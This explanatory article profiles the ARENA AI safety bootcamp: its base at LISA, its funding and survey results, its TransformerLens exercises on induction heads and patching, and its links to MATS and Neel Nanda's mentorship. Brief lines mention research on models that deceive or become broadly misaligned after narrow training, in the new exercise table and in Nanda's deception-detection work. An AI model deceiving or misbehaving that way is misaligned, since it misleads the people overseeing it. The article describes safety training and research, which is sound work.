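# ARENA's ties to LISA, MATS, TransformerLens and London's AI safety organisations

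## What is ARENA, and how did it come to be based at LISA?

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Callum McDougall founded it. Participants attend full-time and in person for four to five weeks, and the exercises are free online for anyone to study. In its call for applicants to the ninth cohort, ARENA listed four goals: find strong participants, train them, introduce them to people already in the field, and help them enter it faster.

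ARENA teaches at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity that runs a shared office and events for AI safety groups in Shoreditch, London. Some of its alumni go on to MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for several months. ARENA's exercises on the inner workings of language models use TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for reading and changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Its exercises on testing models use Inspect, a library from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

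### Format and cohorts

An optional first week covers neural networks and PyTorch, the Python library most researchers use to build them. The next week, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and learn about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. They then spend a week on reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and a week on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The last week is for a capstone project, a short piece of their own research.

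Most days begin with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs and call a teaching assistant over Slack when they are stuck. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match people who work well together. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, visas, housing and meals.

Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and sit an interview. The skills ARENA teaches are just as useful for building commercial AI as for making AI safer, so it selects for how likely applicants are to pursue safety work as well as for technical ability. For the same reason, it advertises mainly in places that people with some interest in AI safety already read. ARENA publishes an impact report after each cohort, and most of the figures below come from the reports on ARENA 4.0 through 8.0.

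| Cohort | Dates | Applications | Participants | Rated value of being at LISA (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | January–February 2024 | – | 11 | – |
| 4.0 | September–October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 8.9 |
| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 330–350 | 28 | 9.6 |
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 9.7 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 9.9 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 9.4 |

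Applications rose by about half between 7.0 and 8.0, while the number of places stayed roughly the same. Of the 571 people who applied for 8.0, 27 started and 26 finished. ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one part of its report and 35 in another, so the acceptance rate was 5 or 6 per cent. Participants' backgrounds have also changed. Ten of the 33 participants in 4.0 had more than four years' experience as software engineers. In 8.0, only four of 26 had more than one year, while twelve held or were studying for a doctorate and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. ARENA scheduled its ninth cohort for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places.

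### From Moorgate to Shoreditch

The curriculum draws mainly on the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), run by the Californian AI safety group Redwood Research, and on a deep-learning syllabus by the researcher Jacob Hilton. ARENA's heavy reliance on exercises comes from MLAB. The first cohort had only five full-time participants, and McDougall used their feedback to revise the material.

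The second cohort was larger and already shared offices with MATS. ARENA announced it as a six-week course starting on 22 May 2023 in the WeWork offices at Moorgate, where SERI MATS was also working. It expected 15 to 25 people and compared the course to MLAB, but with more time for depth and supervised projects. ARENA expected the shared offices to lead to useful research discussions and let participants see up close what a job in AI safety looks like. It makes the same case for LISA in its 2026 call, in nearly the same words. ARENA was therefore arguing for teaching beside working researchers before LISA existed, and before anyone could have surveyed participants there.

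Neither ARENA nor MATS had a permanent home in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker (now Coefficient Giving), had funded the AI company Conjecture to provide London office space for MATS scholars whose cohort had started in Berkeley, and then to host ARENA. After the second cohort, McDougall's team judged that the course had been expensive and could keep most of its value on a much smaller budget. They planned to save money partly through a lower cost per desk at LISA, which had just found office space.

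LISA opened in September 2023. In the post that introduced it, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that London had the people for AI safety research but little shared infrastructure. The leading AI companies had offices there, the government had taken an interest, and many engineers and researchers could not or would not move to California. Yet no other office in the city hosted only AI safety professionals. The founders planned from the beginning to host established training programmes during their seasons, naming MATS and ARENA as examples.

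LISA's founding team of six included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith of MATS. McDougall, ARENA's founder, sat on the advisory board with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and was one of LISA's first tenants. Fox and colleagues described the board as made up of the leads of member organisations, and they relied on it when deciding which new members to admit.

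James Fox, the first name on LISA's team list, directed ARENA 4.0 in 2024 and has advised every cohort from 5.0 to 8.0. Fox has also posted ARENA's calls and reports on the forum LessWrong, along with LISA's advertisement for a chief executive. Kidd is still one of LISA's six trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page, which records an appointment in March 2026.

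MATS relied on the new office at least as much as ARENA did. Henry Sleight, another member of the advisory board, wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the MATS 4.1 cohort "would not have been possible without LISA". He said LISA supplied the infrastructure for the scholars and for the only MATS staff member in London. As an adviser, Sleight is hardly neutral, but his claim is plausible given that MATS had so few staff in the city.

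ARENA 3.0, which ran from 8 January to 2 February 2024, was the programme's first cohort at LISA. ARENA told applicants that they would share the offices with Apollo, the course provider BlueDot Impact, the interpretability start-up Leap Labs and the London MATS cohort. LISA was already planning to move to a larger office around Old Street and Shoreditch. When ARENA 4.0 began in September 2024, ARENA listed the bigger office, where about 80 to 100 people worked, among the main changes since 3.0. It also tripled its intake from 11 to 33. Every later cohort up to 8.0 has met at LISA, and ARENA chose LISA again for 9.0.

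### Legal form and money

According to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry, LISA is the working name of Safe AI London Ltd, a company with its address at 25 Holywell Row in Shoreditch. Its founders incorporated it on 19 June 2023, while ARENA's second cohort was still in progress at Moorgate, and it became a registered charity on 14 January 2025. Its first charitable object is to advance education in AI safety, which a course like ARENA serves.

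ARENA's own legal status is less clear. Small projects often work through a fiscal sponsor, an established body that receives and manages money for them. LISA's founders described this as a service they planned to offer, and no public grant for ARENA names LISA as the recipient. For the second cohort, Open Philanthropy awarded $223,569 to Conjecture, as host, and a companion grant of $146,165 to AI Safety Support, a non-profit that helps people and projects in the field. For the 2025 grant, Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists ARENA itself as the recipient. ARENA may still not be a company in its own right, because funders sometimes list a project by name while another body holds the money. On this evidence, LISA is ARENA's host, and there is no sign that it has ever been its fiscal sponsor.

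Both organisations depend on the same main funder, Open Philanthropy. It first supported ARENA in February 2023, with $18,800, and the two grants for the second cohort followed later that year. It added £100,000 ($127,350) in November 2023 and £245,895 (about $318,000) in July 2024. In January 2025 it made a much larger grant of £817,200, which it raised in May 2025 to £845,790 (about $1.04 million). These grants total roughly $1.9 million. ARENA also thanked Coefficient Giving for supporting 8.0.

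LISA has received more funding, about $3.4 million in total from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave it $237,000 in November 2023, two months after the office opened. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* entries list a further £563,600 (about $739,000) for general support in July 2024 and £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years for the coworking space. The largest award, listed in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), was £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in March 2025.

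These sums allow a rough check on the savings ARENA hoped for. The two grants for the second cohort total about $370,000, or $15,000 to $25,000 for each of the 15 to 25 participants expected. If the 2025 grant was the only funding for cohorts 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, it works out at about £10,000 ($12,300) for each of their 84 participants. The cost per participant seems to have fallen, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall is due to cheaper desks, because the course also became shorter and dropped the stipends of $3,000 to $4,500 planned for 2.0.

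ARENA's grants may also understate what a cohort costs. LISA charges long-term residents rates that vary with their circumstances, and it was founded partly to subsidise its members' office costs. Part of an ARENA grant can therefore reach LISA as rent, and a LISA grant may be paying for some of ARENA's desks. This is convenient for the funder, since money for the building helps several grantees at once, but it concentrates the risk for ARENA and LISA. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in training programmes or in London, both could lose their main support in the same year. One grantmaker made both sets of decisions, so the repeated grants are not two separate endorsements.

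### Working at LISA

Residents can use the office at any hour. LISA provides desks with monitors, meeting rooms, phone booths, lunches, dinners and snacks, and it helps with immigration and accommodation. Without LISA, ARENA would have to arrange much of this itself for the some 30 people it brings in from several continents for five weeks. One participant in ARENA 8.0 praised LISA for removing distractions and inconveniences so that people could get on with their work. A participant in ARENA 7.0 doubted that they would have succeeded remotely.

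The building also hosts events. LISA's strategy overview mentions hackathons, workshops, seminars and discussion groups, and early speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. ARENA participants can attend talks that LISA or other tenants organise, as well as those ARENA arranges.

Lists of who works at LISA differ from year to year. The newest, in ARENA's call for its ninth cohort, names Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, as resident organisations. It also names five programmes for developing researchers or new organisations: LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Pivotal, Catalyze Impact and ILIAD. Leap Labs, a founding tenant, is no longer listed, and neither is the MATS extension, the London phase for scholars who continue after the main programme. ARENA presents its list as a set of examples, so a group missing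 from it may still be there. LISA's earlier advertisement for a chief executive included the MATS extension, and also mentioned individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

Participants talk most about meeting these people by chance. In ARENA 4.0, one participant came across a team at LASR Labs working on almost the same problem and picked up several ideas from it. Another met staff from Apollo and BlueDot whom they thought they could never have approached otherwise. In ARENA 8.0, participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at shared lunches and dinners.

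In 7.0, 26 of 29 participants gave LISA ten out of ten and the other three gave it nine. In 8.0, 21 of 26 gave it ten, and the other five must have averaged about seven to produce the lower average of 9.4 in the table. Some participants liked the bustle, but four in that cohort said the workspace had become crowded enough to affect their concentration. They and others complained of talks held right beside the main working area, too little room to move around the desks, and delays with the entry app and a new turnstile. ARENA attributed the problem to LISA's popularity and said it would work on it with LISA's staff.

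The drop from 9.9 to 9.4 may reflect more than crowding, because other things also went worse in 8.0. Participants had a 40-minute commute from Canary Wharf and slept in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. They rated their overall enjoyment at 8.8, against 9.7 in the previous cohort. Tiredness may have lowered all their ratings a little.

The high scores need similar care. Participants report them on the last day of an intensive course that has cost them almost nothing, to the people who ran it. Averages this close to ten also leave little room to register an improvement. In the survey questions ARENA lists for 7.0 and 8.0, participants rate how far being "in-person at the LISA offices" added to their experience. They could give a ten because they think LISA is a special place, or only because learning in a room with other people beats learning alone. In each cohort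 since 4.0, participants' estimates of how long the material would have taken them by themselves were between nine and eleven weeks, but these compare ARENA with solitary study, not with the same course in another building. Since 2023, ARENA has taught no cohort in an ordinary rented office, with the same staff and exercises, that could serve as a comparison.

The surveys are better evidence of what participants valued while they were there. When ARENA asked the 4.0 cohort for the most valuable thing they had gained, the most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people. But of the 39 gains that ARENA counted in the 8.0 cohort's answers, 18 were machine-learning skills and knowledge, and 12 were personal connections. Some of those connections will have been with fellow participants, whom they would have met wherever the programme was held.

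## How does ARENA use TransformerLens, and what does it give back?

Once ARENA's participants have built a transformer of their own, they use TransformerLens to study models that other people have already trained.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Plenty of open software existed for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. Nanda took many of the main ideas from Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers had built, and aimed to minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. The project's front page lists Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson as maintainers. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes taking over as primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back.

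### How the library works

The user names an open model, such as GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. TransformerLens loads it and, in its original interface (HookedTransformer), converts it to one standard structure. The user can then run the same analysis code on a different model by changing little more than the model's name.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long series of activations for each one. TransformerLens puts a hook point around every activation, with a name that identifies its layer and type. Hook points let a user access a single step inside a layer, whereas PyTorch's own hooks act on whole layers.

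To read activations, the user runs the model with a cache. The run returns the model's predictions and its activations, which the user can look up by name. Storing every activation takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the user can also store only a few and stop the run early.

To change an activation, the user writes a short function and attaches it to a hook point. When the run reaches that point, the function receives the current value and returns a replacement, which the rest of the model uses. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, for example, Nanda disables one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and the model's loss on a sample sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to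 the correct token, averaged over the text, so a rise of 1.45 means that this probability typically fell to less than a quarter of what it was.

### Finding an induction head

ARENA introduces TransformerLens through induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the ones before it, then gathers information from each in proportion to its weight. If a news article mentions Michael Jordan and the name "Michael" appears again later, an induction head puts most of its weight on the "Jordan" that followed the first "Michael", which makes "Jordan" a likely next token. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that links each token to the one before it.

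Random tokens make a better test than a famous name, which the model may have learned in training. The participant draws 50 of them and feeds the model the sequence twice, 100 tokens in all.

If the tokens come uniformly from GPT-2's full vocabulary of V = 50,257, nothing in the first half helps to predict the next one. A model that gives token x the probability q(x) has an expected loss of

−(1/V) Σ ln q(x) ≥ ln V ≈ 10.8 nats,

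where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The two sides are equal only if the model gives every token the same probability, so no model can do better than 10.8 on average. In the second half, every token has appeared before, and the token that followed it then will follow it again. A model that picks up on the repetition can predict almost perfectly, and its loss can fall close to zero. Nanda's notebook draws from only 9,000 of the tokens, which lowers the minimum for the first half to about 9.1 nats. GPT-2 Small's predictions there go from terrible to very good at the halfway point.

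This drop shows that the model can continue the repetition, but not which of its parts are responsible. To find them, the participant examines the cache. A token that first appears at position i appears again at position i + 50. The token that followed it the first time is at position i + 1, 49 places before the second appearance.

The cache holds a grid of attention weights for each head, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. An induction head's large weights form a diagonal stripe 49 places back from the current token. The participant averages the weights along this diagonal to give each head a score between 0 and 1. A head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.014. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer, and head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) scores extremely high.

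The score shows where a head gets its information, but not how much the model depends on the head. To test that, a participant can disable the head with a hook and see how much the loss in the second half rises. A small rise would not prove that the head does nothing, because other induction heads may be doing the same job.

### How McDougall made the exercises

McDougall prefers to start from working code rather than write exercises from scratch. He reproduces the research in his own notebook, then turns the notebook into exercises. For the set on indirect object identification, he began with TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook in which Nanda tries to replicate a Redwood Research study of how GPT-2 Small identifies the recipient in a sentence.

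One of the test sentences is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the next word should be "John". Nanda's main demo shows how to use activation patching to find the activations that matter. The demo compares this sentence with a second version in which John gives the milk, so the answer should be "Mary". It subtracts the model's raw score for "Mary" from its raw score for "John", which gives 4.28 for the first sentence and −2.74 for the second.

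The user then runs the second sentence again, but replaces one activation with its value from the first. The effect of the replacement is

(patched difference + 2.74) / (4.28 + 2.74).

A result of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the first answer. Nanda repeated this for each layer and each position in the sentence. The information that decides the answer stays at the second mention of the giver's name until layers 7 and 8, where attention heads move it to the last token.

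Path patching changes only the effect that one component has on another, whereas activation patching changes everything that depends on the activation. McDougall found that replicating the Redwood study required several kinds of path patching, some complicated. He therefore made the simplest kind the first exercise, in which participants patch the path from one component to the model's final internal state. He spent most of his own coding time on the other kinds and on a single function that could reproduce the study's main results.

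He worked in a similar way on superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have neurons. The first versions of those exercises were largely Anthropic's public notebook with a few lines removed for participants to fill in. Later he noticed that some plotting code contained an important calculation, and he made it a separate exercise. He often added hints where he had got stuck himself. He could do most of each replication in one intense weekend, largely because other researchers had published code he could build on.

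McDougall chose a different library, nnsight, for the exercises on function vectors. Researchers extract these vectors from a model while it performs a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and then insert them elsewhere to make it perform the same task. Participants extract a vector in one run and insert it in another, then use nnsight to do both in a single run. McDougall began with a demo notebook for nnsight and a paper from David Bau's research group, and could ask some of the paper's authors questions. One of his aims was to introduce participants to nnsight, as the induction-head exercises introduce them to TransformerLens. He also thought nnsight might make it possible to teach exercises that need more computing power.

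### What ARENA gives back

ARENA's staff seem to have contributed little code to TransformerLens. The release notes copied on *Transformer-lens*, a page run by the software-security company Safety, list McDougall's first contribution in version 1.1.0 and his fix for an error in the attention code in version 2.2.1. TransformerLens' *Releases* page lists his small correction to the loading function in version 2.7.1. These fixes are useful, but version 2.2.0 alone contains 13 changes, none of them his. McDougall also does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, so he may not have made all these fixes for ARENA.

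Alumni may have contributed more, but the release notes identify people by username and don't show who attended ARENA or who first reported a bug. McDougall has also shared a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name "arena-demos". It works with SAELens, a separate library that took over sparse autoencoder work from TransformerLens.

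ARENA's teaching material is a much larger contribution. The TransformerLens front page lists ARENA's introduction first among its key tutorials, ahead of Nanda's demo. It also recommends ARENA's exercises on building GPT-2 and on indirect object identification, and describes the collection as "a comprehensive practical introduction". Nanda's demo recommends McDougall's tutorial to readers who want something gentler and more structured. In version 2.3.0, Meyer added some ARENA content to the library's repository as a notebook.

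Beginners need this kind of help. In the original interface, for example, a hook can stay attached after an error interrupts a run and silently affect the next experiment. The demo includes a warning about this, but it is a reference guide to the library's features rather than a course.

Since the start of 2024, 154 people have completed the in-person programme. There are no figures for how many of them still use TransformerLens, so the size of this contribution is hard to judge. Participants do leave more confident that they can identify circuits, the groups of components behind a particular behaviour. ARENA found that their average self-rating for this skill rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10 in the 7.0 cohort and from 4.3 to 7.9 in 8.0, but it did not report a test of the skill itself.

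### TransformerLens in the 2026 curriculum

In April 2026, TransformerLens 3.0 introduced an interface called TransformerBridge. Under the old interface, the maintainers had to rewrite every new type of model in the library's own code, and support lagged behind the models that researchers wanted to study. TransformerBridge uses a model's Hugging Face version and attaches hook points to it through an adapter. Larson reported that it supported 48 model architectures and 9,000 models at launch. Version 2.0 had supported about two dozen model families.

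Moving the induction-head exercise to TransformerBridge should be easy. Users still run a model with a cache, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the same hook name for the attention weights as before. The main change is to the line of code that loads the model. Exercises that measure how much each component adds to a prediction need more care. HookedTransformer rearranges a model's weights when loading them to make the model easier to analyse. TransformerBridge does not do this unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Without that mode, participants could get different internal values from those in an older solution, even though the model makes the same predictions.

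Old code still runs, and the TransformerLens migration guide sets no firm deadline for switching, but Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. It is unclear whether ARENA has moved its exercises to the new interface. ARENA finished its last big expansion of the material about seven weeks before TransformerLens 3.0 came out, and its report on the 8.0 cohort lists TransformerLens as a topic without specifying the interface. If the exercises still use HookedTransformer, the first tutorial that the TransformerLens project recommends teaches an interface the project plans to remove.

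The expansion itself may matter more for ARENA's reliance on the library. In February 2026, McDougall announced eight new exercise sets in *New ARENA material*. Three are on interpretability, and five form a new chapter on Alignment Science, which studies how and why models misbehave.

| Exercise set | What participants do | Libraries and tools named |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Train simple classifiers on activations to detect false statements and deception | – |
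| Activation oracles | Use a model that answers questions about activations | – |
| Attribution graphs | Map how a model's internal features affect one another | circuit-tracer, after a version from scratch |
| Emergent misalignment | Study small models that misbehave broadly after narrow training | – |
| Science of misalignment | Check whether apparent misbehaviour has a harmless explanation | – |
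| Reasoning models | Find the steps in a model's reasoning that change its answer | – |
| Personas | Find and adjust activations linked to a model's character | – |
| Investigator agents | Build an AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour | Inspect, Petri |

McDougall recommends the exercises on building a transformer as preparation for all eight sets, but says the introduction to interpretability and TransformerLens is useful only for some. He does not name TransformerLens as a tool for any of the eight. The code may still use it in places, and several sets involve reading and changing activations, which are also basic operations in TransformerLens. But someone studying online can now start on Alignment Science without learning TransformerLens first.

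ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without AI coding help, but McDougall has also changed his advice on this. He now leans towards letting people use language models to move faster and choose which exercises to complete themselves. He argues that the material is still worth using because the code is tested, the explanations connect each topic to the wider field, and some exercises teach people to notice when research goes wrong. In one, participants have to explain why an attempt to steer a model's behaviour failed. If AI can write most of the code, judging the results becomes more important than knowing any one library's commands.

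One ARENA 8.0 participant asked whether the programme should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. Nanda himself has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. ARENA reports that interpretability was still the most popular part of the 8.0 curriculum, though nine of 26 participants chose it as their favourite, down from 15 of 29 in 7.0.

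The fall may have had more to do with the crowded schedule than with the subject. ARENA had added linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs to the five-day week without removing TransformerLens, induction heads or indirect object identification. Several participants found the pace more intense than in other weeks, and some said they got through only about half the material.

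## Does ARENA lead into MATS and Neel Nanda's mentorship?

Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, mentors new researchers at MATS. ARENA has pointed people towards MATS since 2023. After the second cohort, McDougall's team said they were excited about participants moving on to programmes that would develop them as independent researchers, such as SERI MATS. Several people from that cohort had gone on to another of these programmes, ERA's summer fellowship in Cambridge.

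Some people have done both ARENA and MATS, but there is no automatic route between them. MATS advises applicants who want stronger technical skills to join bootcamps such as ARENA or ML4Good. The published MATS admissions process does not reserve places for ARENA graduates or let them skip any stages.

### How MATS works

ARENA participants work through exercises with existing solutions, while MATS fellows work on unanswered questions under a mentor who knows the area. Some mentors give close technical direction and others mostly discuss the overall plan. Each fellow also has a research manager. MATS describes the role as checking in regularly, giving feedback on plans and helping when a project stalls.

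MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. In 2026 it added an autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year. The next fellowship runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives those in technical streams up to $16,000 a month for computing. It has 631 alumni and reports that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

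Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about four in five applicants succeed. This extension phase once brought many MATS researchers to LISA. Extension fellows now typically work from MATS's own offices or other approved locations, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, so ARENA participants may meet fewer of them over lunch than in 2024. Many mentors, including Nanda, are still in London.

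### Getting in

The general application includes written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track, the one closest to ARENA's curriculum, then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who pass apply to particular streams. Mentors interview them or set further tasks, and MATS then matches applicants with mentors using both groups' rankings.

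About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 of them (5 to 6 per cent) received offers. ARENA 8.0 accepted about the same share of its applicants. The two applicant pools differ, but ARENA is also hard to get into, even as a first step towards MATS.

ARENA isn't a necessary step either. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* is by someone who joined the OpenAI safety team's stream in autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their résumé. Some participants in ARENA 8.0 went in the opposite direction, having just finished another AI safety programme.

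ARENA doesn't always finish before MATS applications are due. The MATS deadline for autumn 2026 fell two weeks into ARENA 8.0. The deadline for winter 2027 was 6 September 2026, ten weeks after ARENA 8.0 ended and a month before ARENA 9.0 began. Participants in ARENA 9.0 therefore had to apply before their course started, and it could help them only with mentors' interviews and tests.

### Nanda's stream

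Nanda runs his own admissions alongside the main process. For the winter 2026 round, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours to write a summary. He wanted a clear account of a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, and preferred applications that taught him something new.

About 32 people then joined a paid, five-week exploration phase online. For the first three weeks, they worked part-time on reading, talks and research projects lasting a few days. They spent the last two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them, mostly based on the sprint, for 12 weeks of in-person research. Each pair works towards a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week.

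The next round kept this structure. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives an application deadline of 23 December 2025, an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March, and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August. The exploration phase again had about 32 places and the research phase about eight. Nanda is also listed as a MATS mentor for winter 2027.

ARENA's material has a modest role in Nanda's application guide. He strongly encourages applicants to use language models, and provides a folder of text files for the models to read. The folder contains ARENA's tutorials, along with papers, his own posts and the source code of important libraries. Applicants can therefore use ARENA as a reference for an AI assistant without doing the exercises. Those who prefer to do them can take as long as they like, because general study doesn't count towards the 20 hours.

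Nanda doesn't reward long preparation, though. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had little earlier experience of interpretability. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* summarises his advice to newcomers as studying the relevant material and then starting on short research sprints. The capstone week is the part of ARENA most like his application task, as participants have to choose a question and decide what would count as an answer. Nanda accepts existing research, so someone could submit an interpretability capstone, but he holds such work to a higher standard.

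People who reach the exploration phase often get into MATS even if Nanda doesn't choose them. In summer 2025, five of them found other mentors there, and he helped eight to ten more turn their sprints into papers. Arthur Conmy, who runs another interpretability stream, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in the general admissions process for summer 2026. Thirteen of them (57 per cent) were ranked by at least one stream as candidates it wanted, compared with 19 per cent of all empirical applicants at the final stage. Fourteen of the 23 scored too low to pass the central review, but eight of those were still ranked. Some of these rankings may have come from Nanda. Even so, his exploration phase has a documented connection to other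 MATS streams, which ARENA lacks.

### From ambitious to pragmatic interpretability

Applicants who know Nanda through TransformerLens may have an outdated idea of the research he wants. Ambitious interpretability tries to explain everything a model does in terms of its parts. The circuit for indirect object identification is a small example of what this might look like. Since mid-2024, Nanda has become more pessimistic about explaining a whole model this way. In July 2025, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that interpretability could still help if researchers combined it with other techniques.

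In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind had changed direction and now chooses problems that matter for safety, checking its progress on tasks it can measure with today's models. Examples include detecting deception and working out why a model did something alarming. The method might involve the model's activations, but it could be as simple as reading the model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes. In *Neel Nanda*, MATS describes this as using "whatever is the right tool for the job".

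This makes the choice of problem more important for applicants. Nanda still accepts basic science but has a higher bar for it, and he advises people to try the obvious method before a complicated one. He considers sparse autoencoders useful, for instance, but warns that people can easily waste effort on them when something simpler would work as well. A technically excellent study of one more circuit in GPT-2 Small could therefore lose to a simpler project on why a current model misbehaves.

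ARENA's older interpretability exercises are better preparation for the first kind of project. The sets McDougall added in 2026 on linear probes, emergent misalignment and reasoning models are much closer to Nanda's current interests.

### The people in both programmes

McDougall started working on AI safety full-time after attending MLAB, the Redwood bootcamp that ARENA later drew on. He had already founded ARENA when he worked with Nanda on *Copy Suppression* (2023). McDougall, Conmy and Cody Rushing contributed equally to the paper, and Thomas McGrath and Nanda were the other authors. *Copy Suppression* explains the main function of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes the model less likely to repeat it.

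McDougall later spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before joining Google DeepMind, where Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team. The two have continued to publish together, and ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists a 2026 conference paper they co-wrote on how language models plan ahead when they write rhymes. McDougall's career shows how closely ARENA's founder works with Nanda, but it is weak evidence of what the course does for participants, because he taught it.

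Conmy went through MATS himself, worked at Google DeepMind, and has since moved to Anthropic. He and McDougall both spoke in the interpretability week of ARENA 8.0. Nanda has spoken at LISA but was not among that cohort's speakers. In the final week, Matthew Wearden of MATS gave a careers talk and Q&A. A participant in 8.0 could hear from a MATS mentor and a member of its staff within a month. These talks give participants useful information about applying, and perhaps the confidence to do it, but there is no evidence that they improve participants' chances of selection.

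### How many ARENA alumni enter MATS?

Neither ARENA nor MATS has published how many ARENA participants go on to MATS. ARENA grouped the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 by whether they had or wanted a job in AI safety, but didn't count those who were going to MATS. Nanda has given the occupations of 33 recent scholars, including nine current or recent doctoral students in machine learning, seven undergraduates and five former software engineers. He didn't say how many had taken ARENA.

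MATS has come closer to testing whether a course like ARENA helps people get in. Its analysis *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares what summer 2026 applicants reported about themselves with whether any stream ranked them. It measures each predictor by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher on it than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

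| Predictor | AUC, all applicants | AUC, empirical applicants at the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the applicant's ranking of AI risks matched MATS's own | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The number of kinds of activity people had taken part in barely predicted success. But this count gives ARENA the same weight as any other activity, however short or easy, so ARENA could make a real difference that the count doesn't capture. MATS couldn't easily look at individual programmes because the application form mistakenly showed the follow-up questions about courses to people who said they had attended a research programme, and vice versa. Only the answers of people who had ticked both are reliable.

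Getting into MATS is also different from doing well there. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined three earlier cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Application information explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings. The analysis included education, coding scores and, for two cohorts, reviewers' judgements of research independence, but not ARENA attendance.

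In a summary of this work, MATS (2026) reported that scores on its general coding test predicted admission well but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because most people with low scores never got in, which left little variation to study. Still, alumni acceptances may be a poor measure of a bootcamp's success, since better coding could get someone into MATS without making them better at research.

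### Does ARENA improve people or select them?

ARENA alumni may do well because the course taught them something. They may have been likely to do well anyway, since ARENA is so selective. A place at ARENA may also impress other programmes, whatever the person learned there. This signalling helps the individual but adds little to the field if it only changes which of several good applicants those programmes accept.

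*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that ARENA currently works mainly as a signal. Its author, a research manager at MATS who has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, considers the programme valuable but objects that its exercises are small and self-contained, with right answers and ready-made tests. Researchers, by contrast, have to decide what to study, design an experiment and set up the computers to run it, often with an AI writing much of the code.

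The author would replace the teaching with four one-week research sprints on interpretability, evaluations, fine-tuning and a subject of the participant's choice. An optional week beforehand would cover research engineering and skills such as project management. Applicants would have to pass a test showing they already know ARENA's material. MATS fellows could mentor the sprints and gain some practice at supervising.

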